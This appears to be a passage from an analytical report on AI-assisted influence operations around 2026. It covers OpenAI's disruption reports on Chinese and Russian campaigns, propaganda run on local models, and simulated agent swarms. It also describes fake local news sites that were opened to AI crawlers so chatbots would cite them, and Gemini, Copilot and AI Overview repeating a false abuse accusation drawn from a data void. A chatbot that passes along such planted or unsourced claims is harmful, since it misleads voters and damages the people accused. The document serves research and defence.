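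ChatGPT's refusals were also inconsistent. It refused to help plan the campaign, yet OpenAI wrote that the user had "used ChatGPT to edit" status reports on the wider programme. Editing these reports still helped the people running the programme, though less directly than planning an attack on a politician would have. The editing requests also gave OpenAI its best evidence. If ChatGPT had rejected every request about these operations, the user might have stopped pasting in documents, and OpenAI might never have learned about the 300 operators or the hashtag.

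The ban came after the user had shared all this, and it removed only one person's access to an editing tool. OpenAI did not publish the date of the ban, so readers can't tell whether investigators watched the account for a while or discovered it later. If OpenAI had banned the account immediately in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report on the Takaichi campaign, and as far as anyone can tell, the campaign would still have gone ahead.

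The 2024 ban on A2Z worked better because its operator relied heavily on OpenAI's models. The Chinese teams apparently had other models all along, so they did not need to replace ChatGPT when OpenAI banned the user. Their use of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 is unconfirmed but plausible. Both are open-weight models from Chinese companies, and OpenAI had previously caught users in China who wanted to monitor social media with open-weight models.

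Withholding a model under OpenAI's former persuasion threshold would not have stopped the teams, because they could have kept using Qwen. Only the developers of the Chinese models could have withheld those, and only before publishing them, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Even then, a persuasion threshold might not have applied, because the operators wanted help with memes, short comments and paperwork, which don't require an unusually persuasive model.

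None of these measures could stop a campaign run on another model. OpenAI's monitoring was still valuable because it exposed a programme that outsiders had seen only in fragments. It could do so only because an official chose to use an American chatbot for routine editing. If the official had used a local copy of Qwen instead, OpenAI would have had no record of the work.

### Propaganda from a desktop computer

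In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested how much of a campaign's writing someone could automate without any AI company being able to monitor it. He used four models small enough to run on ordinary hardware: versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with up to 30 billion parameters, and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser.

He gave each of the four models eight invented personas. Every persona had an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction to agree or disagree. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. The models replied as these personas to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Half of the replies answered the original post, and the other half answered the comment that the original poster had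 found most convincing. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total.

No human graded them. A local copy of Qwen scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance, and Olejnik averaged the three. He also calculated a separate score for ideology:

Ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence is how closely the reply matches the persona's politics, and intensity is how strongly it expresses them. Both are scored from 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the reply contains typical cues, such as an appeal to national identity from a far-right persona, and 0 if it doesn't. A reply with an adherence of 4, an intensity of 3 and a typical cue scores 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.4.

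Olejnik found that the choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. A banned operator with good persona instructions can therefore move them to another model without losing much. He also found that the models stuck more closely to the persona's ideology, and produced more extreme content, when answering a counter-argument. Part of that effect may come from the scoring formula, which gives a more heated reply a higher score even if it matches the persona's politics no better.

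A larger weakness of the grading is that the judge was a version of Qwen, as was one of the four models it graded. Olejnik repeated the grading with the judge's randomness turned off and got almost the same scores, but consistent scores may not match what a human reader would notice. The experiment is good evidence that cheap local models can stay in character over thousands of short replies, though Olejnik did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone.

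He did cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which extra training made a small open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as GPT-4o in several settings. This is a problem for thresholds as well as bans, because someone else can train an open-weight model to be more persuasive after its developer has tested it, found it unremarkable and released it.

Olejnik concluded that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns from how their accounts behave in conversation. He suggested that the personas' consistency might reveal them, since real people's tone and opinions vary more from one discussion to the next. The idea is reasonable, but an operator who reads the paper could tell the model to vary its tone. Platforms would also have to do the detection, because the developer of a model run locally never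 sees the conversations.

He also argued that states would avoid models hosted by other companies, because the provider could expose their aims and targets. The Chinese user's prompts exposed both. Even if an organisation has its own models, its staff may not always use them.

### Simulated campaigns and the missing swarms

Olejnik later studied whole campaigns instead of single replies. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network and ran influence campaigns on it with up to 100,000 AI agents. They could run the same population with and without the operators, a comparison that studies of real operations usually lack.

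The simulation has three kinds of agent. Civilians are ordinary users, each with a persona and a place in a network of followers. Operators run public accounts and try to move civilians' views towards a goal. A manager, invisible to the civilians, watches the results and sends the operators instructions. The campaign has ten phases, from reconnaissance and narrative design to amplification, adaptation and evaluation. The current phase determines what the operators may do.

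Suppose operators want civilians to trust a fake news site, and one of them posts a link to it. The post can affect a civilian only if it appears in their feed or search results and they see it. The system then records an exposure, a language model judges how the post bears on trust in the site, and a fixed rule determines whether and how much the civilian's trust changes. If average trust rises by 4 points with the operators and by 1 point without them, the campaign's effect is 3 points.

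The researchers showed that they could run such campaigns at scale and trace an overall change in belief back to the posts that caused it. But they also chose the rule that converts exposures into changes in belief, so making the simulated people easier to persuade would make the campaign look more effective. They wrote that their measure "does not estimate real-world persuasion". The simulation is better suited to comparing assumptions, for example by removing half the operators partway through to see whether the remaining accounts can carry on. It can't measure how dangerous a particular model is.

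Real operators do not seem to have reached this point. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, including Olejnik, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate, adapt and divide the work. This is a stricter standard than one operator managing a set of AI personas, as in the for-hire service Anthropic exposed in 2025. The researchers also noted that nobody had tested small local models in a real coordinated campaign.

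The lack of evidence of swarms is some reason to think they are rare, but it would be a stronger one if every operator used a hosted model. If a swarm ran on local computers, only the social media platforms would have much chance of noticing it.

Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns to combine people and AI at first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and platform access while models translate, vary the messages and maintain personas. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The Chinese programme appears to fit this description, since it still employed hundreds of people even though its AI models supposedly handled monitoring, profiling, translation and content.

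### A false video that chatbots repeated

In all these cases, the operators used the AI themselves. In two campaigns before the American midterms of November 2026, ordinary people encountered the operators' material through chatbots. One involved the false video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

On 20 October, an X account in the name of one of Talarico's former pupils posted videos of a man who said that Talarico had sexually abused him at school in San Antonio in 2012. Talarico had taught at that school, which made the story more credible. Lead Stories tracked down the real former pupil the next day (*Fact Check*, 2026). He said that he was not the man in the video, that the accusation was false, and that Talarico had been a great teacher. He thought someone had used pictures from his Facebook account to make the video. A detection tool rated both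 clips more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the former pupil's denial is strong evidence on its own.

Jessica Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that more than 850,000 people viewed the video within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

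The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, and the sources it cited did not mention the matter. The question was harder than it looks because an accusation did exist. A good answer would have said that it came from a single X account and that no reliable source had confirmed it.

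Brandt attributed the failure to a data void, a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no established outlet reporting the accusation. Journalists have good reasons not to repeat an unconfirmed accusation of abuse, but their silence left the chatbots with little except the false story. Brandt thought it unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted the chatbots or simply benefited from them.

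Chatbots had looked much better in an earlier test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), published in August, describes an experiment in which NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all the chatbots and AI Overview pointed out that the premise was wrong.

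The results are compatible because of timing. NPR checked the chatbots' answers against fact-checks from NewsGuard, so someone had already investigated those stories, while the Talarico video was less than a day old. A test on familiar falsehoods can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it will be when a new one first appears, which may be when its answers matter most if people are already voting.

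Banning users would not have prevented this. The people asking Gemini and Copilot about Talarico were presumably voters and other curious people who had done nothing wrong, and Storm-1516 did not need an account with either company to get its claim into the chatbots' answers. The group probably used some company's or developer's model to make the video, and a ban there might have helped if investigators had found the account in time. But the group could have switched to another video generator or run one itself. X suspended the key account spreading the video after more than half a million people had seen it.

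A persuasion threshold would not have covered it either. Gemini and Copilot could do harm without being unusually persuasive, just by repeating something false to people who trusted them. The relevant test before release would be whether a model's answer discloses that it found no reliable source for a serious accusation. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, but these were not enough on this question.

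Nobody outside the companies knows how many people got the false answer. Google and Microsoft could count how often their tools repeated the claim, but neither responded to NewsGuard's requests for comment. Brandt argued that the claim carried more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a post. This is plausible, but she offered no measurement of the effect on belief.

### News sites written for AI crawlers

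The second campaign was more clearly designed for machines. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes research by VisionHeight, an Israeli security firm, on a network of fake local news sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". VisionHeight first reported 37 sites in six states, and later found that the network covered at least 14 states and 460 pages. Each state usually had five or six sites, some posing as news outlets and others as opinion pages, and they cited one another.

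The pages repeated the claim that a particular candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. This claim appeared hundreds of times with small changes, so few human readers would have stayed long. The sites' owners had also set them up to admit the crawlers that major American AI companies use to collect web pages for AI systems. Many real news organisations block these crawlers.

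A voter in North Carolina might ask a chatbot which candidate for a local office is better on housing. When the chatbot searches the web, it may find very little reporting on the race, and the local newspaper may block its crawler. But one of the fake sites has a page that answers almost exactly that question. The chatbot uses the page and may cite it, so the voter sees what looks like the judgement of a local newspaper.

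This works without retraining the model, because the chatbot reads the page when the voter asks the question. Small races suit the method because searches find little about them for most of the campaign, and the operator doesn't have to publish before journalists do.

VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as its first source for an answer. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on 30 October that ChatGPT was also picking up fake local news sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. Google's products did not promote them. These findings show that the method can work, but not how many voters saw such an answer or whether it changed any votes. VisionHeight did not attribute its network to anyone, and a domestic group could have built it as easily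 as a foreign government.

Even if OpenAI had been able to identify the operator and ban them from ChatGPT, the sites would have stayed online. The operator may not have used a chatbot at all, since a simple program could fill in the same sentence with different names and issues. A persuasion test would also have measured the wrong thing, because the text only had to match the words of a question closely enough for a search to find it.

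The difference Huo found between ChatGPT and Google's products suggests a more useful control. A company that runs a chatbot can choose which sites the chatbot relies on, and can distrust obscure outlets that mostly cite one another. It can also warn users when the chatbot has found only thin or doubtful sources, as Brandt recommended. These measures would work without anyone identifying the campaign's operator, and would apply equally to a site whose text came from a local model.

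## The data centre campaign: a report in which OpenAI had a stake

In June 2026, OpenAI published a report on two Chinese operations that hardly anyone had noticed. One campaigned against the data centres that AI companies depend on, and the other was apparently connected to fake accounts that attacked OpenAI. Readers have to take much of any disruption report on trust, which is harder when the company holding the evidence stands to gain from the public's reaction.

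### Two campaigns without an audience

OpenAI named the first operation "Data Center Bandwagon" and judged that its operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips about electricity bills. Some of this material drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The comments blamed data centres for the rising price and argued that ordinary households would end up paying it. Probably fake accounts on X posted the comments and comic strips next to links to genuine news stories.

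The same operators targeted Chinese people abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about America's failings. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. If it had worked, the criticism would have come from a real person with an existing audience.

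The second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons about American trade policy. One cartoon showed President Trump swinging a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labelled "Global Future", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). The operators specified that the cartoons show Trump but never China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested comments in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. Some of their Chinese text repeated antisemitic tropes.

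Both groups prompted in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, but their documents and requests are better evidence of their origin. The Data Center Bandwagon operators uploaded a report on how to build accounts that platforms would not detect. A Tech and Tariffs user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform, and asked for content that would benefit China. This group also asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, in language typical of China's public security system. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind Tech and Tariffs, and even for Data Center Bandwagon it did not say which client, if any, had ordered the posts about electricity. The evidence of a Chinese origin is therefore good, but the evidence of state direction is weaker.

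OpenAI rated the Tech and Tariffs operation Category One on Nimmo's scale, and most of the operation's posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI did not rate Data Center Bandwagon and wrote only that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". The omission is odd because OpenAI also wrote that Data Center Bandwagon's content appeared on several platforms, which would make it Category Two even if nobody read it.

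### OpenAI's interest in the case

Beginning in late 2025, a set of X accounts posted complaints that their owners' ChatGPT data had been compromised and that the owners' lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI linked the accounts to Tech and Tariffs through their public behaviour. Some of them reposted a Tech and Tariffs post that ChatGPT had written, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. Apart from those reposts, none of the complaining accounts seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI called the complaints "entirely false". They probably were, since the accounts were new and had few or no followers, but OpenAI was judging an accusation against itself, using records that only it holds.

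The posts about electricity were more awkward because they concerned a real grievance. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, held a capacity auction for 2027/2028 that reached the maximum permitted price, $333.44 for each megawatt kept available for a day, but still fell short of PJM's reliability target, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup they opposed building data centres in their communities. A Harvard/MIT poll found only 32% opposed and 40% in favour, so measured opposition varies a good deal between surveys, but either figure represents tens of millions of people.

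OpenAI was pushing for more data centres at the time, and parts of its report read like a policy paper. OpenAI described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The report had only two cases, both about American technology policy, whereas earlier ones had usually covered many cases on different subjects.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI". Five days before the report came out, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that industry groups blamed China for the backlash but could not say how many posts China was behind. The known posts about the auction dated from January, five months before OpenAI's report. However, OpenAI had also taken about three months to publish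 its findings on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, so the delay is weak evidence that it waited for a useful moment.

Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no signs that the campaign succeeded. A company that only wanted to discredit its opponents would have had little reason to say so. OpenAI argued that the case mattered for what it revealed about Chinese intentions, which is a reasonable argument for reporting on a failed operation. It compared the campaign to one in 2022, when the pro-Beijing network Spamouflage attacked Lynas, a rare earths company planning a plant in Texas. The conflict of interest is easier to see in OpenAI's choice of cases and wording than in its findings.

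### How others used the findings

By June, some politicians and investors were making the much larger claim that China was paying Americans to oppose data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that NPR checked the tax documents of one of them and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to its revenue over the previous decade.

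OpenAI's report was about fake accounts and contained no evidence that China funded any American group. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) nevertheless expected it to fuel claims of such funding. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, used the findings to attack Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of data centres, but conceded that the campaign seemed to have had little effect.

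Independent researchers who looked for a wider foreign campaign found little. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika had tracked the debate on several platforms for a year and concluded that Americans were leading it. The two exceptions Graphika noted were a network of AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a group of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that posted AI-made images attacking data centres, possibly just to earn money. 404 Media found such images on Facebook with thousands of likes each. People seeking advertising revenue may well have reached far more Americans than the Chinese contractor did.

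### Checking the posts

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. X had a stake too, since its owner, Elon Musk, also runs AI businesses that need data centres. X published a few screenshots but did not name any accounts, give engagement figures or explain what the rest of the accounts had been doing.

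Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, used the screenshots to check the claim. One showed the hashtag "capacityauction", which few people would use by chance. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June. Linvill searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Linvill concluded that the two companies had found the same campaign, and that X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers.

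Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts about data centres. That slightly overstates the evidence, because people can read a post without liking it or replying, and his search would have missed posts that didn't use the hashtag. But his evidence still supports OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign failed. X's announcement, which included the screenshots, had 3.2 million views within days.

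The check was possible because the companies had published a searchable phrase and Clemson had kept posts that X had taken down. Other claims in OpenAI's report are harder to test.

| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts posted about data centres | Find the posts, with an archive of suspended accounts |
| Hardly anyone responded | Count likes and replies on the posts they find |
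| The accounts attacking OpenAI belonged to the Tech and Tariffs network | Examine the published screenshots |
| ChatGPT made the text and images | Nothing conclusive without the prompts |
| The operators worked for a Chinese government contractor | Nothing conclusive without the prompts and the uploaded documents |

Outsiders also don't know what OpenAI left out. It has published totals of the networks it disrupted, but not how many it investigated or how it decided which to write up. Suppose it had found five operations attacking data centres and five promoting them, and published only the first five. Its report could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers. Nothing suggests that this happened, but nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out. An independent auditor could check by reading the full list of investigations, without making any user's prompts public.

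Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. He advised taking such research "with a pinch of salt". His caution is fair, but only the companies have access to most of the evidence, so ignoring their reports would leave the public knowing even less.

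Researchers used to get more data. In October 2022, Twitter gave the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* recounts that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. DiResta helped to run the Stanford group, so she has her own reasons to defend its work, but the figures show how much a data release adds. Political pressure later closed the group, and X released no comparable data in August 2026. DiResta also found it remarkable that almost three months had passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement.

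### Paid influencers on the other side

While the Chinese operators were failing to turn Americans against data centres, an American group was paying for messages that suited the AI industry. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The client was Build American AI, which the newsletter Obsolete describes as a "dark money" group, meaning a political organisation that doesn't disclose its donors.

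Build American AI is a sister organisation of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given the fund $25 million. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set it up but says he is not involved in its daily decisions. OpenAI says that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, and that the company has no affiliation with either group and has "not provided funding or any other support". In June, the executive director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied being one.

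OpenAI announced the June report under the heading "Global Affairs", the name of Lehane's department. This may not mean much, because the company's October 2025 report on malicious uses appeared under the same heading. There is no evidence that anyone at Leading the Future influenced the investigation.

Paying influencers differs from Data Center Bandwagon, in which Chinese operators used fake American personas to intervene in another country's politics. The influencers are real people who address their own followers and could have turned the money down, and the group paying them is American. The law regulates such payments loosely, and Obsolete does not allege that these were illegal. Viewers who don't know about the $5,000 are still misled about why an influencer has started talking about China.

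Obsolete also describes some conduct closer to the methods in disruption reports. A contractor for Build American AI used AI "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship. Obsolete does not identify the models behind the invented journalists. If they were OpenAI's, the company might have had grounds to ban the accounts under its own rules, but outsiders could not tell whether it had investigated.

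### Whose operations appear in the reports

Russia, China and Iran appear most often in public reports of influence operations, including in Meta's running totals. OpenAI has also reported on commercial firms in Israel and the Philippines and a network in Rwanda, among others, but its longest investigations mostly concern Russia and China. In its June report, OpenAI says its mission requires disrupting misuse by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies".

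The most obvious explanation for the imbalance is that these governments run many such operations, but investigators' methods probably add to it. Some of the signals they look for, such as VPN use and prompts in a language that doesn't match the persona, fit operators in Russia and China especially well. A contractor in Virginia writing posts for an American agency would show neither signal. They would work American office hours, write natural English and look much like any other marketing firm. Leads from Western governments and researchers may also point investigators towards the West's adversaries.

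Western governments run covert operations too. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) reports that in August 2022 Stanford and Graphika analysed pro-Western operations linked to the Pentagon, after Twitter and Meta had removed well over 100 accounts. American companies can therefore catch and expose their own government's contractors. Doing so takes some independence, and OpenAI may find it harder while it presents its investigations as a defence of "democratic AI". The number of cases from each country is a poor guide to how many operations it runs.

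### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

Researchers can sometimes measure what a model did for an operation without help from its developer. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Linvill, who later checked X's disclosure, worked on the study. The site mixed invented stories about Ukraine with a steady stream of ordinary-looking news that made it seem genuine. Its false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts reached members of the US Congress.

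Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date, the operators used a model to rewrite the articles, so the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3. Other notes showed that the model also scored articles for importance, probably to help choose which ones to use.

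Because the change had a clear date, Wack and colleagues could compare the site before and after it. They had downloaded almost everything the site published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had hired more staff or made other changes at the same time.

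To measure breadth, they used a statistical model that estimates how much of each article concerns each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that is about topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero. With natural logarithms, a 90/10 split between two topics has an entropy of about 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the site adopted AI.

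The entropy figure is weaker evidence of breadth than it appears, because the researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles. A site that published one article on each of 28 topics would score zero despite its breadth. The change in sources is more convincing. Before September, the operators needed articles that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a Fox News report or a Russian one and have the model add a cynical tone towards NATO or a bias towards Republicans. This counts as uplift, although a team of human writers could have done the same at greater cost.

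Wack and colleagues tested persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, and asked people how far they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim much more than people who had not read it. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. Twenty articles on one subject can't establish that the two kinds of text are equally persuasive, and the survey did not test whether the effect lasted.

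A persuasion test before release compares pieces of text much as this survey did, so it could have detected a change in persuasiveness but not the rise in output. But the study includes no figures for how many people read the site. If readership stayed the same, more than doubling the number of articles may have changed very little.

Still, other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis, which they cannot do with OpenAI's account of its cases. The method only works on operations that have a public archive and a visible date when they began using AI, and few operations have both. OpenAI can find such dates more easily, because its records show when a banned operator first used its models.

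## False think tanks and fake journalists: the first Category 5 rating

DC Weekly hid a Russian operation behind an invented newspaper. In August and October 2026, OpenAI reported three operations with more elaborate false fronts. Two used fake research institutes, and the third used seven fake journalists. One of the three operations was the first that OpenAI had rated Category 5, although its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior.

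### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI discovered the first of these operations by following its social media posts. A group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, generated short posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

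OpenAI sampled 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and others had the wrong author. For example, an article from the Migration Policy Institute, a real think tank, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of its actual authors was Kate Hooper, so whoever copied it may have confused the two names.

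The copied articles made the site look competent because they were usually genuine scholarship. The listed experts often knew nothing about the site. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute was founded. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations reported that the site listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

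The most original part of the site was a "sovereignty index", a supposed measure of how independent countries were. OpenAI found that it favoured Russia and denigrated Western countries. But it did not always put Russia first, which made it harder to dismiss. One report said the United States had the highest score in the world, then accused President Trump of giving up some of the country's autonomy in Beijing.

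An index is useful for propaganda because people can repeat its scores without the argument behind them. A newspaper columnist comparing France with Turkey might quote a score from an institute that appears to employ Fukuyama, even if they would never quote an anonymous Telegram channel. OpenAI reported no example of this.

ChatGPT did not write the articles or the country reports. The operators told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They were less careful with the site, where an article on Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and "traffic-light coalition" is the German nickname for a government of socialists, liberals and greens.

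The institute's own accounts had few subscribers and its posts typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One user had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and another had it write German posts for one of them, "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three because it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching authentic audiences.

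Only some of those channels posted about the institute, and only sometimes, so the rating is weak evidence that the false think tank itself reached anyone. OpenAI thought the operation mattered more for the infrastructure it had built than for its audience.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute rejected the allegations after the French newspaper Le Monde covered them. Readers can compare the copied articles with the originals, which are online. The Russian connection is harder to check because it depends on OpenAI's account records. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were related to the Russian operators.

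### Dark Clark and its real researchers

The second think tank, the Social Research Center, had real staff. It described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed it on 8 October. Operators in Russia appear to have controlled it through a fake persona called Mia Clark, so OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark".

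The operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center, many of them original research. It concluded from the available evidence that the staff did not know they were working for Russians and had done the research in good faith.

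The Social Research Center was a stronger disguise than the Burke Institute's list of borrowed names. A journalist who contacted the Burke Institute's experts could quickly discover that something was wrong, but one who contacted the Social Research Center might have reached a real researcher who sincerely denied any connection with Russia.

The operation's political work aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and partly to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Most of it had little to do with India. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fakes circulated online. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks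 and official denials.

Those responses are good evidence of reach but poor evidence of persuasion. Officials seldom deny a rumour that nobody has heard, but many people may first encounter a claim through the denial, where it is already labelled as false.

### The fake order to schools in Lima

The operators' most successful deception, by their own account, began in May 2026, when they emailed schools in Peru from a fake address that appeared to belong to the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Russian propaganda has long used Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and many Poles associate his movement with wartime massacres of Poles.

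The operators reported to their superior that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. They then claimed to have placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press that accused Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America. OpenAI found matching stories, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

If the reports are accurate, the operators got other people to create a real event, then publicised it with a false explanation. A reporter who checked would have found real schools and genuine photographs, and the schools would have said, truthfully as far as they knew, that the education authority had told them to do it.

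The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The operators emailed schools as the education authority | The operators' own claims |
| Some schools held events and sent photographs | The operators' reports to their superior |
| Stories appeared in Peru and Poland | Published articles that OpenAI found |
| A Polish politician reacted | Some of the same articles |
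| The operators were responsible for the coverage | The operators' own claims, which fit the published articles |

### What the Category Five rating depends on

On Nimmo's scale, press coverage in Peru and Poland would be enough for Category 4, and the Polish politician's reaction raises it to Category 5. The operation could get that rating without convincing the politician, one of 720 members of the European Parliament, or reaching many people through them.

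The operation could arguably be rated higher, because Category Six includes concrete action in response to an operation, and holding a school event because of a forged order would qualify. But the main evidence that the events took place as described is the operators' own reports, which OpenAI had good reason not to rely on.

OpenAI warned that the operators had claimed credit for some successes that were not theirs, and that their accounts of their own impact "cannot be taken at face value". They were writing for a superior, who presumably wanted successes. This matters most for the last row of the table. If the operators had noticed a scandal in the Peruvian press and claimed it as their own, the Polish reaction would not be evidence of their reach. An operator report describing the email would be strong evidence that they were responsible if it was written before the first news story appeared,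 and much weaker evidence if it was written afterwards.

OpenAI evidently thought the operators were responsible, since it wrote that "the Russian fake" had both drawn on and added to tensions between Ukrainians and Poles. The forged email is also a very specific detail to invent, so the rating is reasonable. Still, it depends on one politician's reaction and on accepting part of what people known to exaggerate said.

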